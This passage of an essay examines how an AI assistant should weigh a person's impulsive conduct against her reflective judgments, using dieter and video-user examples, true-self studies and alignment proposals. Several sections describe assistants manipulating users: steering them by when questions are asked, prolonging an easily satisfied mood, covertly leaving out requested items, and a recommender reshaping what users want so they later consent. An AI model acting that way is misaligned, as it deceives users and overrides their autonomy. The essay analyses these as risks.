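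Jon Elster proposed identifying the authentic self as the one that makes plans to constrain the other, since typically only one does. A drinker who wants to stop will pour away his whisky, but when he wants a drink he rarely plans ways to keep himself from staying sober. Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, argues that impulsive selves can plan too. During the Second World War, some Americans who heard radio appeals for war bonds telephoned at once to commit themselves before their caution returned. Similarly, a man who expects his disciplined self to book an alcohol-free weekend in the mountains could volunteer to be on call at work to make the trip harder to arrange. If both selves can plan, planning doesn't show which one is authentic.

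Cowen sees no reason to assume that people are better off when their rule-making self wins. He accepts that they often are where alcohol or hard drugs are involved. But he thinks that people can become rigid and unhappy if it wins too often, and he credits our impulsive selves with much of our fun. His main example is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who regulated his meals, walks and bedtime to the minute, and ordered his servant to get him up at five however much he pleaded. Cowen's other examples include workaholics, tightwads and compulsive exercisers. *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) gives a reason to expect such cases. It holds that personal rules are the most effective way to become consistent but have compulsive side effects.

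Cowen says that he relies on argument and anecdote, and the anecdotes are open to other readings. Kant, for example, was proud of his routine and did extraordinary work. The possibility of too much discipline still matters, because excessive discipline and weak discipline can leave the same kind of record. A man who believes he should work every evening but spends two of them with friends falls short of his own verdict, just as the video user does. Under the authority argument, his evenings with friends are errors, and an assistant that accepted the argument would help him eliminate them. The danger is greater for someone with anorexia, who may judge calmly and for years that she eats too much. Schelling notes that our usual sympathy with efforts to resist food rightly doesn't extend to hers.

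### The rational agent inside the shell

The authority argument's last premise is a claim about what people would do if nothing interfered with their reasoning. Behavioral economists often rely on a similar claim. They have shown that people's choices depend on seemingly irrelevant details, and many respond by trying to work out what a person would have chosen without the distortion. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that economists simply assume the agent and its preferences, since psychology explains only the shell.

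One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others were given the mug first and then said whether they would sell it back at each price, and their median was $7.12. Losing something seems to feel worse than failing to gain it, which explains the difference but doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. To say which value the inner agent would choose, we would have to know more about that agent than that it is rational, and we can't learn that from the experiment.

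Infante and his co-authors accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks an expensive one has made a mistake, because everyone can rank the prices. No such ranking exists for an apple and a chocolate bar. When a parent limits a small child's chocolate, the parent may be right about the child's health, but the child isn't mistaken to want something pleasant.

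They also quote the test for bad decisions that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use to justify nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without restricting them. By this test, a decision is bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The last condition guarantees that the video user's choice counts as bad, because complete self-control means doing what she judges best, which is reading. Without that condition, she could pay full attention, know everything about both evenings and still choose the videos.

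Defenders of the approach have tried to do without the inner agent. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attributed to him. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On this account, we get a corrected preference by holding a person's actual attitudes to a standard of coherence, so it doesn't have to come from any mechanism inside her. This answers the charge of bad psychology but doesn't identify the correct price of the mug, since a student could become coherent by changing either figure to match the other.

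The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel instead built a standard from choices alone. In their framework, one option is better for a person than another if she never picks the second when both are available, however the choice is presented. A student whose own two valuations match the medians is better off with the mug than with $2, and better off with $10 than with the mug. For any sum between $3.12 and $7.12 her choices conflict, so the standard gives no ranking. It can rank more options if there is independent evidence that she misunderstood one of the choices. The video user would choose reading at breakfast and videos at night, so the standard would not rank the two unless somebody could show that she misunderstands her options at one of those times. Withholding a ranking is honest, but it leaves a designer without guidance when a user's choices conflict, which is when the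 designer wants it.

### Whose true self?

A designer who has to choose may feel that one side of the user is more real than the other. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied where that feeling comes from by asking people whether someone's change, for better or for worse, reflected that person's true self, the self "deep inside". People were more likely to say it did when they considered the change morally good.

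Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated this work in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, a registered replication, in which journals review the plan before researchers collect the data. According to *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, they found the same effect when people had to pick one answer, but it was smaller. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in answers that a factor accounts for, was 0.39 in the original study and 0.20 in the replication.

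The original researchers also found that the answers depended on the observers' own values. Consider a conservative Christian man who is attracted to men and believes that homosexuality is a sin. Given the same facts about him, liberals tend to see his desire as part of his true self and his verdict against it as a distortion, while conservatives tend to see the reverse.

The same thing happens with descriptions that sound more neutral. Earlier studies found that people's judgments about what someone values, whether he is happy and whether he has shown weakness of will depend on whether they approve of what he does. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) used five experiments to trace these effects to the belief that a person's true self is good. So when a designer reports that a user "gives in" to videos, the description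 may already reflect the designer's opinion of videos.

These experiments studied people judging strangers from short descriptions, and nobody has shown that designers with months of data judge users the same way. But designers usually know even less than the participants did about why a user acts as she does, and their judgment affects far more people. A team that admires reading will tend to see the reader as the real user, while a team that thinks people work too hard might see the real user as the woman who finally relaxes at nine in the evening. Both could say their product serves what users truly want.

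The experiments also predict that readers will see a good boy beneath Huck's bad conscience, so the strength of that impression is poor evidence for Arpaly's account of his motives. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves. Huck was right to protect Jim because slavery is wrong, and that would still be true if his deepest self were as prejudiced as his opinions.

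A designer can test her own judgment by reversing the content of a case and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a user spends eight evenings in ten reading to his daughter, and judges every morning that he should have gambled on cryptocurrency instead, as his friends do. If the designer trusts the video user's verdict but this man's conduct, she is relying on a view about what is good for people, not on a rule about which signal is real. She may well be right, but she should defend the view as her own instead of presenting it as a finding from his data.

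## What an assistant should learn and do if the two diverge

Neither a person's conduct nor her verdicts are always right, so an assistant has good reason to learn about both. It has to use what it learns to predict what she will do and to judge how well things go for her. One function is enough for both jobs if she has a single reward and only a little noise in her choices, because she mostly does what is best by that function. But if her conduct and her endorsement diverge, she will often do something other than what she would endorse, and an assistant that uses one function for both jobs will make bad decisions, however accurately it has learned that function.

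### Stocking the kitchen

The dieter with the donut and the kale smoothie shows how this happens. Her system 1 values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while her system 2 values them at $-1$ and 1. With a control cost of $\psi = 3$, she takes the donut when both are in front of her. Suppose an assistant does her shopping, and she then has one snack or nothing, where having nothing is worth 0 to both systems.

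An assistant that knows only her conduct has seen her take the donut every time, so it buys donuts. An assistant that knows only what she endorses expects her to eat the kale and sees no harm in also buying donuts, perhaps for visitors, so it stocks both. An assistant that knows both rewards and the control cost can predict what she will eat from each kitchen and then evaluate the result.

| In the kitchen | What she has | Value to system 2 |
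|---|---|---|
| Donuts only | Donut | $-1$ |
| Donuts and kale | Donut | $-1$ |
| Kale only | Kale | 1 |
| Neither | Nothing | 0 |

When there are no donuts, she has nothing to resist and takes the kale without effort. An assistant that knows only her conduct is wrong about what is good for her, and one that knows only what she endorses is wrong about what she will do. Either way she ends up with $-1$, which is worse for her than an empty kitchen.

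The last column assumes that system 2's reward is the standard. Let $k$ be the value the assistant puts on a unit of system 1's reward when it evaluates an outcome. The donut is then worth $k - 1$ and the kale 1, so the kitchen with only kale is better if $k < 2$. If she wants the donut only out of compulsion, $k$ should be 0. If she enjoys donuts and enjoying them is part of what makes her life good, $k$ should be higher.

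Her choices can at best reveal $\psi$, which predicts what she will eat. They don't reveal $k$. If the assistant set $k$ equal to $\psi$, it would value the donut at 2 and the kale at 1, and go back to buying donuts.

### Leaving out the donuts unasked

Suppose the assistant is confident that $k$ is well below 2. It could stop buying donuts and not tell her. She could fairly call this paternalism, meaning interference with someone's choices for her own good without her consent. The table shows a gain of 2 units, but that figure leaves out her interest in running her own life. It also depends on the assistant being right about what she endorses, and on her endorsement being right about her, which it may not be.

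The assistant can't avoid influencing her, though, because it has to buy something, and a kitchen full of donuts affects what she eats as much as a kitchen without them. But some kinds of influence are much harder to justify than others. If she asked for "some snacks", kale is one reasonable way to fill a vague request, and she can still walk to a bakery. If she put donuts on the list, leaving them out overrides an instruction. Throwing away donuts she bought herself would be even worse.

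The assistant could ask her instead, but her answer depends on when it asks. If it asks when she is about to eat, she wants donuts in the house. If it asks about tomorrow's snack, she agrees to a kitchen with only kale. Both answers are sincere. An assistant could therefore steer her toward kale by always asking a day ahead, and still describe the result as her free choice.

It could instead offer her a commitment device and let her decide how strict to make it. She might choose a rule that the assistant will buy donuts only with a day's notice. The rule doesn't permanently remove any option, but in the model she would never order a donut, because a day ahead she prefers kale. A dieter with $\psi = 5$ would need two days' notice, since she still prefers the donut for tomorrow. If the assistant imposed the same delay without asking, it would interfere with her, though less than if it refused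 to buy donuts at all.

Consent to a commitment device doesn't always make it safe to provide. A person with anorexia might calmly and repeatedly ask an assistant to lock away her food, and the assistant should refuse. Refusing requires a judgment about her health, so an assistant can't avoid all such judgments by doing only what people authorize in advance. It can reserve them for cases of serious harm and let dieters decide for themselves about donuts.

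### Adding up wanting, liking and approving

An assistant could also try to combine everything it knows into one score. Some researchers have proposed doing this with the three categories of wanting, liking and approving. The assistant would estimate liking from facial expressions or questionnaires, wanting from choices, and approving by asking people to rate outcomes. A man on a diet who still has a sweet tooth might have these scores:

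| Outcome | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He saw sugar and ate it | 8 | 9 | $-6$ | 3.7 | $-6$ |
| He saw sugar and refused it | $-3$ | $-4$ | 6 | $-0.3$ | $-4$ |
| He never saw any sugar | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 0 |

An assistant that maximizes the average score gives him sugar. One that goes by approval alone prefers that he see sugar and refuse it. That is an odd goal for a helper, since he dislikes the experience and gains only one point of approval over never seeing sugar. An assistant that maximizes the lowest of the three scores keeps sugar out of his sight. It seems hard to dispute the weaker principle that one outcome is better than another if it scores higher on all three measures, but that principle can't rank any two of these outcomes.

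The scores also have to be on a common scale, but 8 points of liking may not be comparable to 8 points of approval. If the assistant multiplied his approval scores by 2, never seeing sugar would have the highest average. If it multiplied them by 8, refusing sugar would. Multiplying them would not change which outcome has the highest lowest score, but moving the zero point could. If he had rated everything 7 points higher for approval, the lowest score for eating sugar would be 1, higher than the lowest score for any other outcome.

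The number of categories also affects the result. Liking and wanting both favor the sugar, so a simple average counts the sweet tooth twice and approval once. If the assistant first averaged liking and wanting into a single score for impulse, and then averaged that with approval, never seeing sugar would win by 2.5 to 1.25. It would also win if a designer kept liking and wanting separate but split approval into health and self-respect, giving both the original approval scores. The designer could make either change without learning anything new about the man.

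Some rules favor balance by penalizing large shortfalls more than small ones. For example, the assistant could subtract each score from an ideal score, square the differences and choose the outcome with the smallest total. With an ideal of 100, it would choose eating sugar, because all the scores are so far from 100 that the total depends almost entirely on the sum of the scores. With an ideal of 10, it would choose never seeing sugar. The result changes at an ideal of 13, yet few designers would think of setting this number as a moral choice.

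A veto is easier to understand. The assistant might reject any outcome with an approval score below 0 and pick the best average among the rest, which again means keeping sugar out of sight. This prevents two impulses from outweighing a considered judgment. But when the veto applies, only approval counts. A workaholic who disapproves of evenings with friends would never have one, however much he liked and wanted them.

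The scores can't determine which rule to use. A designer could ask the man, but he might favor approval after lunch and the average late at night. A designer could also fit the rule to a broader measure, such as his satisfaction in hindsight, but that only makes satisfaction the standard, and satisfaction depends on memory and luck. A more modest approach would be to try a rule on snacks, where mistakes do little harm and he can change the rule, before using it for his savings.

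### Letting preferences about preferences decide

Perhaps the person has already chosen a rule without stating it. The video user wishes she felt less drawn to videos, which suggests that her desire for them should count for less. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behavior alone can't identify a reward, has proposed building a complete utility function from preferences like these. Charlie Steiner, another AI safety researcher, describes and criticizes the plan in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*. The system collects many simple preferences, each with the mental picture of the situation in which the person holds it. It sorts them by level, with preferences about the world at the bottom and preferences about preferences above them. Then it works down from the top, using each level to adjust how it combines the levels below.

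Suppose the user's desire to watch videos has a weight of 5 and her desire to read has a weight of 3. A mild wish to be less drawn to videos might reduce the 5 to 4, and the assistant would still recommend videos. A strong wish might reduce it to 2.5, and the assistant would recommend reading. A higher-level preference changes the recommendation only if it is strong enough, so not every passing regret overrides her desire to watch. The weights come from the user where possible, though a designer still has to decide how to measure them.

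Steiner thinks the plan relies too heavily on what people say about how they should reason. If he doesn't trust an AI, he says, adding more steps of this kind makes him trust it less, because people's stated principles would often be disastrous if a machine carried them out. Huckleberry Finn could have sincerely endorsed the principle that feelings should never outweigh duty. If that principle had been near the top of the system, it would have reduced the weight of all his sympathy for Jim at once. A mistaken preference about preferences can do more harm than a mistaken preference about a snack, because it can affect everything below it.

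Steiner also argues that a system trained only to predict people wouldn't learn their values. Values belong to a level of description less detailed than biology but more detailed than population statistics, and training only for accuracy can favor a more detailed level. An excellent model of the dieter might track her blood sugar and the smell of the donut but contain nothing that corresponds to her belief that she should have kale. In the discussion below Steiner's comments, a critic replied that people learn each other's values despite having different brains, and that a detailed model might represent those values in its own terms.

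Steiner's answer concerns new situations. Today the same habits suit a person who wants to be healthy and a person who wants to keep her organs as they are. If artificial organs became better than natural ones, the first person would want them and the second would not, so a system that had learned the wrong description of what either wanted would serve that person badly. Language models now use words like "health" much as people do, so choosing the right description is easier than it was when Steiner wrote in 2019. But a model that can use both "healthy" and "pleasant" correctly still has to learn how much each should count for this dieter.

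Many people would also reject a summary of their "real" preferences, even if they agreed with every item in it, because they would object to a machine telling them who they are. If the assistant then steered them toward accepting the summary, it would be changing their preferences to make its own model correct.

### Asking before changing someone

Ashton and Franklin start from that danger, since a recommender that learns a person's preferences will also change them. They discuss two earlier remedies. One is to recommend what a user would have liked if she had never used the system, so that the system gains nothing by changing her. The other is to penalize the system for "unnatural" changes, meaning those that random recommendations would not have caused. They object that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes, and that only a person's preferences about her own preferences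 can distinguish the welcome changes from the others. They also think that a system wrongs people if it keeps them from changing in ways they want.

They propose that if a recommender can predict how an item will affect someone's tastes, it should ask for that person's consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content so they can avoid films likely to affect them in certain ways. A recommender could also show people the tastes it has inferred from their behavior. If it had inferred that someone loved 1970s musicals, he could tell it that he didn't, and it could treat the evenings he spent watching them as an anomaly.

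Asking about every item wouldn't work, because a video that strengthens a taste by half a percent isn't worth a question. But 200 such videos would multiply the taste by about 2.7, so the app would have to ask about the trend, for example whether she wants the next few months of recommendations to make her more interested in short videos. To answer, she would have to imagine having different tastes, and the app would have to forecast those tastes honestly even though it may profit from one of the answers.

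Ashton and Franklin concede that consent would make manipulation harder but perhaps not impossible. A recommender could first change what people want to want, and then change their tastes with their permission. If the video app spent a year showing its user essays about how foolish self-improvement is, she might stop wishing she read more, and then sincerely consent to another year of videos. Ashton and Franklin say nobody knows how easily a system could do this.

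### Judging a life from its end

A designer could try to avoid choosing among a person's changing preferences by waiting to see how she feels in the end. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, include a requirement of this kind in a mathematical sketch of how an AI system should treat people whose preferences it affects. They let $\theta_t$ stand for a person's preferences at time $t$, including her passing wants, goals, commitments and values. The course of events up to a final time $T$ is $\tau$. The system may pursue its best estimate of her well-being only if

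$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she would be with the whole course of events by her final preferences, and $\varepsilon$ is the most dissatisfaction that the designer will tolerate. This protects someone who hates an evening of practice but is glad a year later that she learned the piano.

It doesn't protect someone whose final preferences the system created. In this invented example, an assistant can fill the user's year with videos or novels, or make no recommendations. Each number is the value of the whole year according to one set of preferences.

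| Assistant's policy | By her preferences now | By those she would have after a year of videos | By those she would have after a year of novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend videos | $-1$ | 5 | $-4$ |
| Recommend novels | 2 | $-3$ | 6 |
| Recommend nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She would look back with satisfaction on either a year of videos or a year of novels, because her preferences would change to favor whichever she had spent the year on. Her preferences at the end of the year therefore give the assistant no reason to avoid the videos, although the videos would make the year worse by her present preferences.

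Kanwal and Tran draw on a 2024 paper in which Micah Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward as something that an AI's actions can change. By Kanwal and Tran's account, that paper shows that existing methods implicitly favor a person's earlier or later preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning favors the preferences she has when she demonstrates a task, training on human ratings favors those she has after seeing the result, and a typical recommender favors whatever engages her at the moment. Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious alternative, that a system should act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. In the table, only recommending nothing meets this standard. Kanwal and Tran object that the standard would often lead to inaction. It is also unclear what inaction would mean for an assistant that has to do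 the shopping.

Kanwal and Tran instead add further limits to the test of final preferences. One restricts how far the system may move a person from where she would otherwise have been:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between her expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, which might be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, what a human tutor would do. The sum of these distances over time must stay within a budget, and no single distance may exceed a maximum. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum as a limit on speed.

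As written, though, the maximum limits how far she has moved, not how quickly. Suppose her taste for videos would stay at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 without the app. One policy raises it to 0.6 in the first week and holds it there for ten weeks. Another raises it by 0.01 a week until it reaches 0.6. The largest distance from 0.5 is 0.1 under both policies. Summed over the ten weeks, the distances are 1.0 and 0.55, so a tight enough budget on the sum would exclude the sudden change, but it would equally exclude a sudden and welcome enthusiasm for novels.

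Kanwal and Tran also want the different layers of a person's preferences to support one another, and suggest that a system could help by encouraging deliberation or offering commitment mechanisms. But an app could also end the user's conflict by persuading her that there is nothing wrong with videos. Her preferences would then agree, and she would be satisfied at the end. Two more of their requirements limit this kind of persuasion. The system must not make her factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out telling her that using screens late doesn't affect her sleep if it does. And when it is uncertain what she wants, it should favor keeping her options open. Neither requirement would rule out a year of accurate, one-sided essays in praise of relaxation, so the limit on influence has to be the main protection.

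Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when a person's preferences are already changing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. A designer who allows more influence in such cases is judging which changes are improvements. Kanwal and Tran don't claim to avoid such judgments, and want designers to state them openly.

### Keeping choices and reasons apart

An assistant can keep separate estimates of what a person chooses and what she considers important, and ask her about conflicts, instead of merging its evidence into one ranking before it acts. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) applies part of this approach to data from a Dutch municipality's energy policy survey. The 1,376 participants had divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them had also written reasons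 for at least one choice. Human readers had labeled those reasons with values such as cost-effectiveness, leadership and self-determination.

One method ranked each person's values from their choices alone, using a table of the values each policy usually expresses. Another counted how often each value appeared in the person's reasons. The most successful method combined the two and gave priority to reasons when they conflicted. For example, a participant might give points to a policy that lets residents run their own energy projects. The table links that policy to cost-effectiveness, among other values, but her written reasons might mention only self-determination. The method would then stop counting her points for that policy as evidence that she cares about cost-effectiveness.

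Two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method based on choices alone. The margin was that large partly because the table linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so the method based on choices ranked it first, or tied for first, for every participant. The method based on reasons alone did almost as well as the combined method. The evaluators also agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the participants which value mattered more to them.

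Liscio and colleagues then tested whether a system should first consult the people whose choices and reasons conflict most. They simulated the consultations by giving the system the existing labels for those people's reasons. Consulting these people first worked no better than picking people at random. The method tended to select people who had written very little, so a large measured conflict often meant only that the system had little information about their reasons.

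An assistant might do better to ask the person a question if her answer would change what it does. Suppose it thinks $k$, the value to the dieter of a unit of system 1's reward, is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The kitchen with only kale beats the kitchen with donuts by $2 - k$, a gain of 2 or a loss of 2, so acting on a guess gains nothing on average. If she can say reliably whether enjoying donuts matters to her, asking gains 1 unit on average. Asking whether she would prefer a different brand of kale probably isn't worth the interruption.

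### Asking what matters about the choice

Even if an assistant learns what a person wants to do about donuts, it may not learn much about what she wants to do about cake. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences and plain text both record too little of what people value. A ranking shows that someone put her career before her friends, but not whether she did it from ambition or under pressure. An instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't specify what helping means when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values. If a user says she wants to live healthily, an assistant with such a model might find out that she wants to have energy and enjoy moving around, rather than get the best possible blood tests.

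Klingefjord and colleagues developed a method that asks people what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. Some began with a position, such as that ChatGPT should tell her not to have one because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they considered whether she could consult mentors with more life experience, or connect the decision to her own faith. Participants then judged which values were wiser to follow in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value had not won.

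With this approach, an assistant could find value in a person's conduct that her verdict on it leaves out. If the video user described the evenings she was glad about, she might mention laughing with her sister. The assistant could then suggest calling her sister, which might suit her better than a book or another hour of videos.

Edelman and colleagues say thick models don't impose any one idea of a good life, but the models are meant to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. Deciding that the dieter's pleasure in donuts is a taste and not a value comes close to deciding that $k$ should be 0. A designer can give good reasons for that decision, but the dieter could reasonably disagree. Edelman and colleagues also describe the approach as mostly theoretical so far, and leave open how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think about her values or subtly manipulating her.

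### What good assistance requires

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain how an assistant could do well by its own measure by keeping a person in whichever mood is easiest to satisfy. Suppose it has one reward for her mornings and another for her evenings, and tries to maximize their total. If she is easier to satisfy in the evening, it gains by prolonging her evening mood, for example by suggesting one more video. Having separate rewards for separate contexts doesn't prevent this if the assistant adds them up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it should compare outcomes only within a given sequence of contexts and have no preference between sequences, although they say nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

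They also doubt that an assistant should aim to satisfy a person's preferences at all. They distinguish learning what a user prefers from learning how to assist someone with those preferences, and propose training assistants on people's judgments about good assistance. In their view, a good assistant is uncertain about what a person values and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting hold in another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It sometimes puts her values ahead of an immediate request, and it allows those values to change without manipulating her.

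This account gives more guidance on how an assistant should respond than on whether a request or a value should prevail when the two conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a single reward good enough for narrow tasks in which people readily trade off what they care about, such as buying groceries. But the dieter example shows that even buying groceries can involve a serious conflict, so an assistant can't decide from the type of task alone whether it needs to model both objectives.

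Companies that build assistants now publish their own standards of good assistance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out what Anthropic wants from its assistant and is used in training. It asks Claude to consider a person's immediate desires, the goals behind them, her unstated standards, her right to make decisions within her own life, and her wellbeing, which includes her "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests. Helpfulness, in this account, is not pleasing the user or following instructions naively. The document also asks Claude to care for people without being paternalistic or dishonest, and to treat them as adults who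 can determine what is good for them.

These are statements of intent, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to them. They generally prefer judgment to strict rules because rules often fail in situations nobody anticipated, and they accept that this makes behavior less predictable. This leaves much to the assistant's judgment when a user has two objectives, since her long-term flourishing may favor one and her immediate desires the other.

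In one of their examples, a programmer wants Claude to fix a bug in a way that it disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug her way. By analogy, an assistant that receives an order for donuts could mention the diet once and then buy them. But the programmer has given one instruction, whereas the dieter may say at breakfast that she wants no donuts and then order some at eleven at night. If she only expressed a hope at breakfast, the assistant should probably remind her of it and follow the later request. If she set up the rule of a day's notice herself, knowing that she would want to break it, the assistant has a good reason to keep to it that night and let her change it in the morning.
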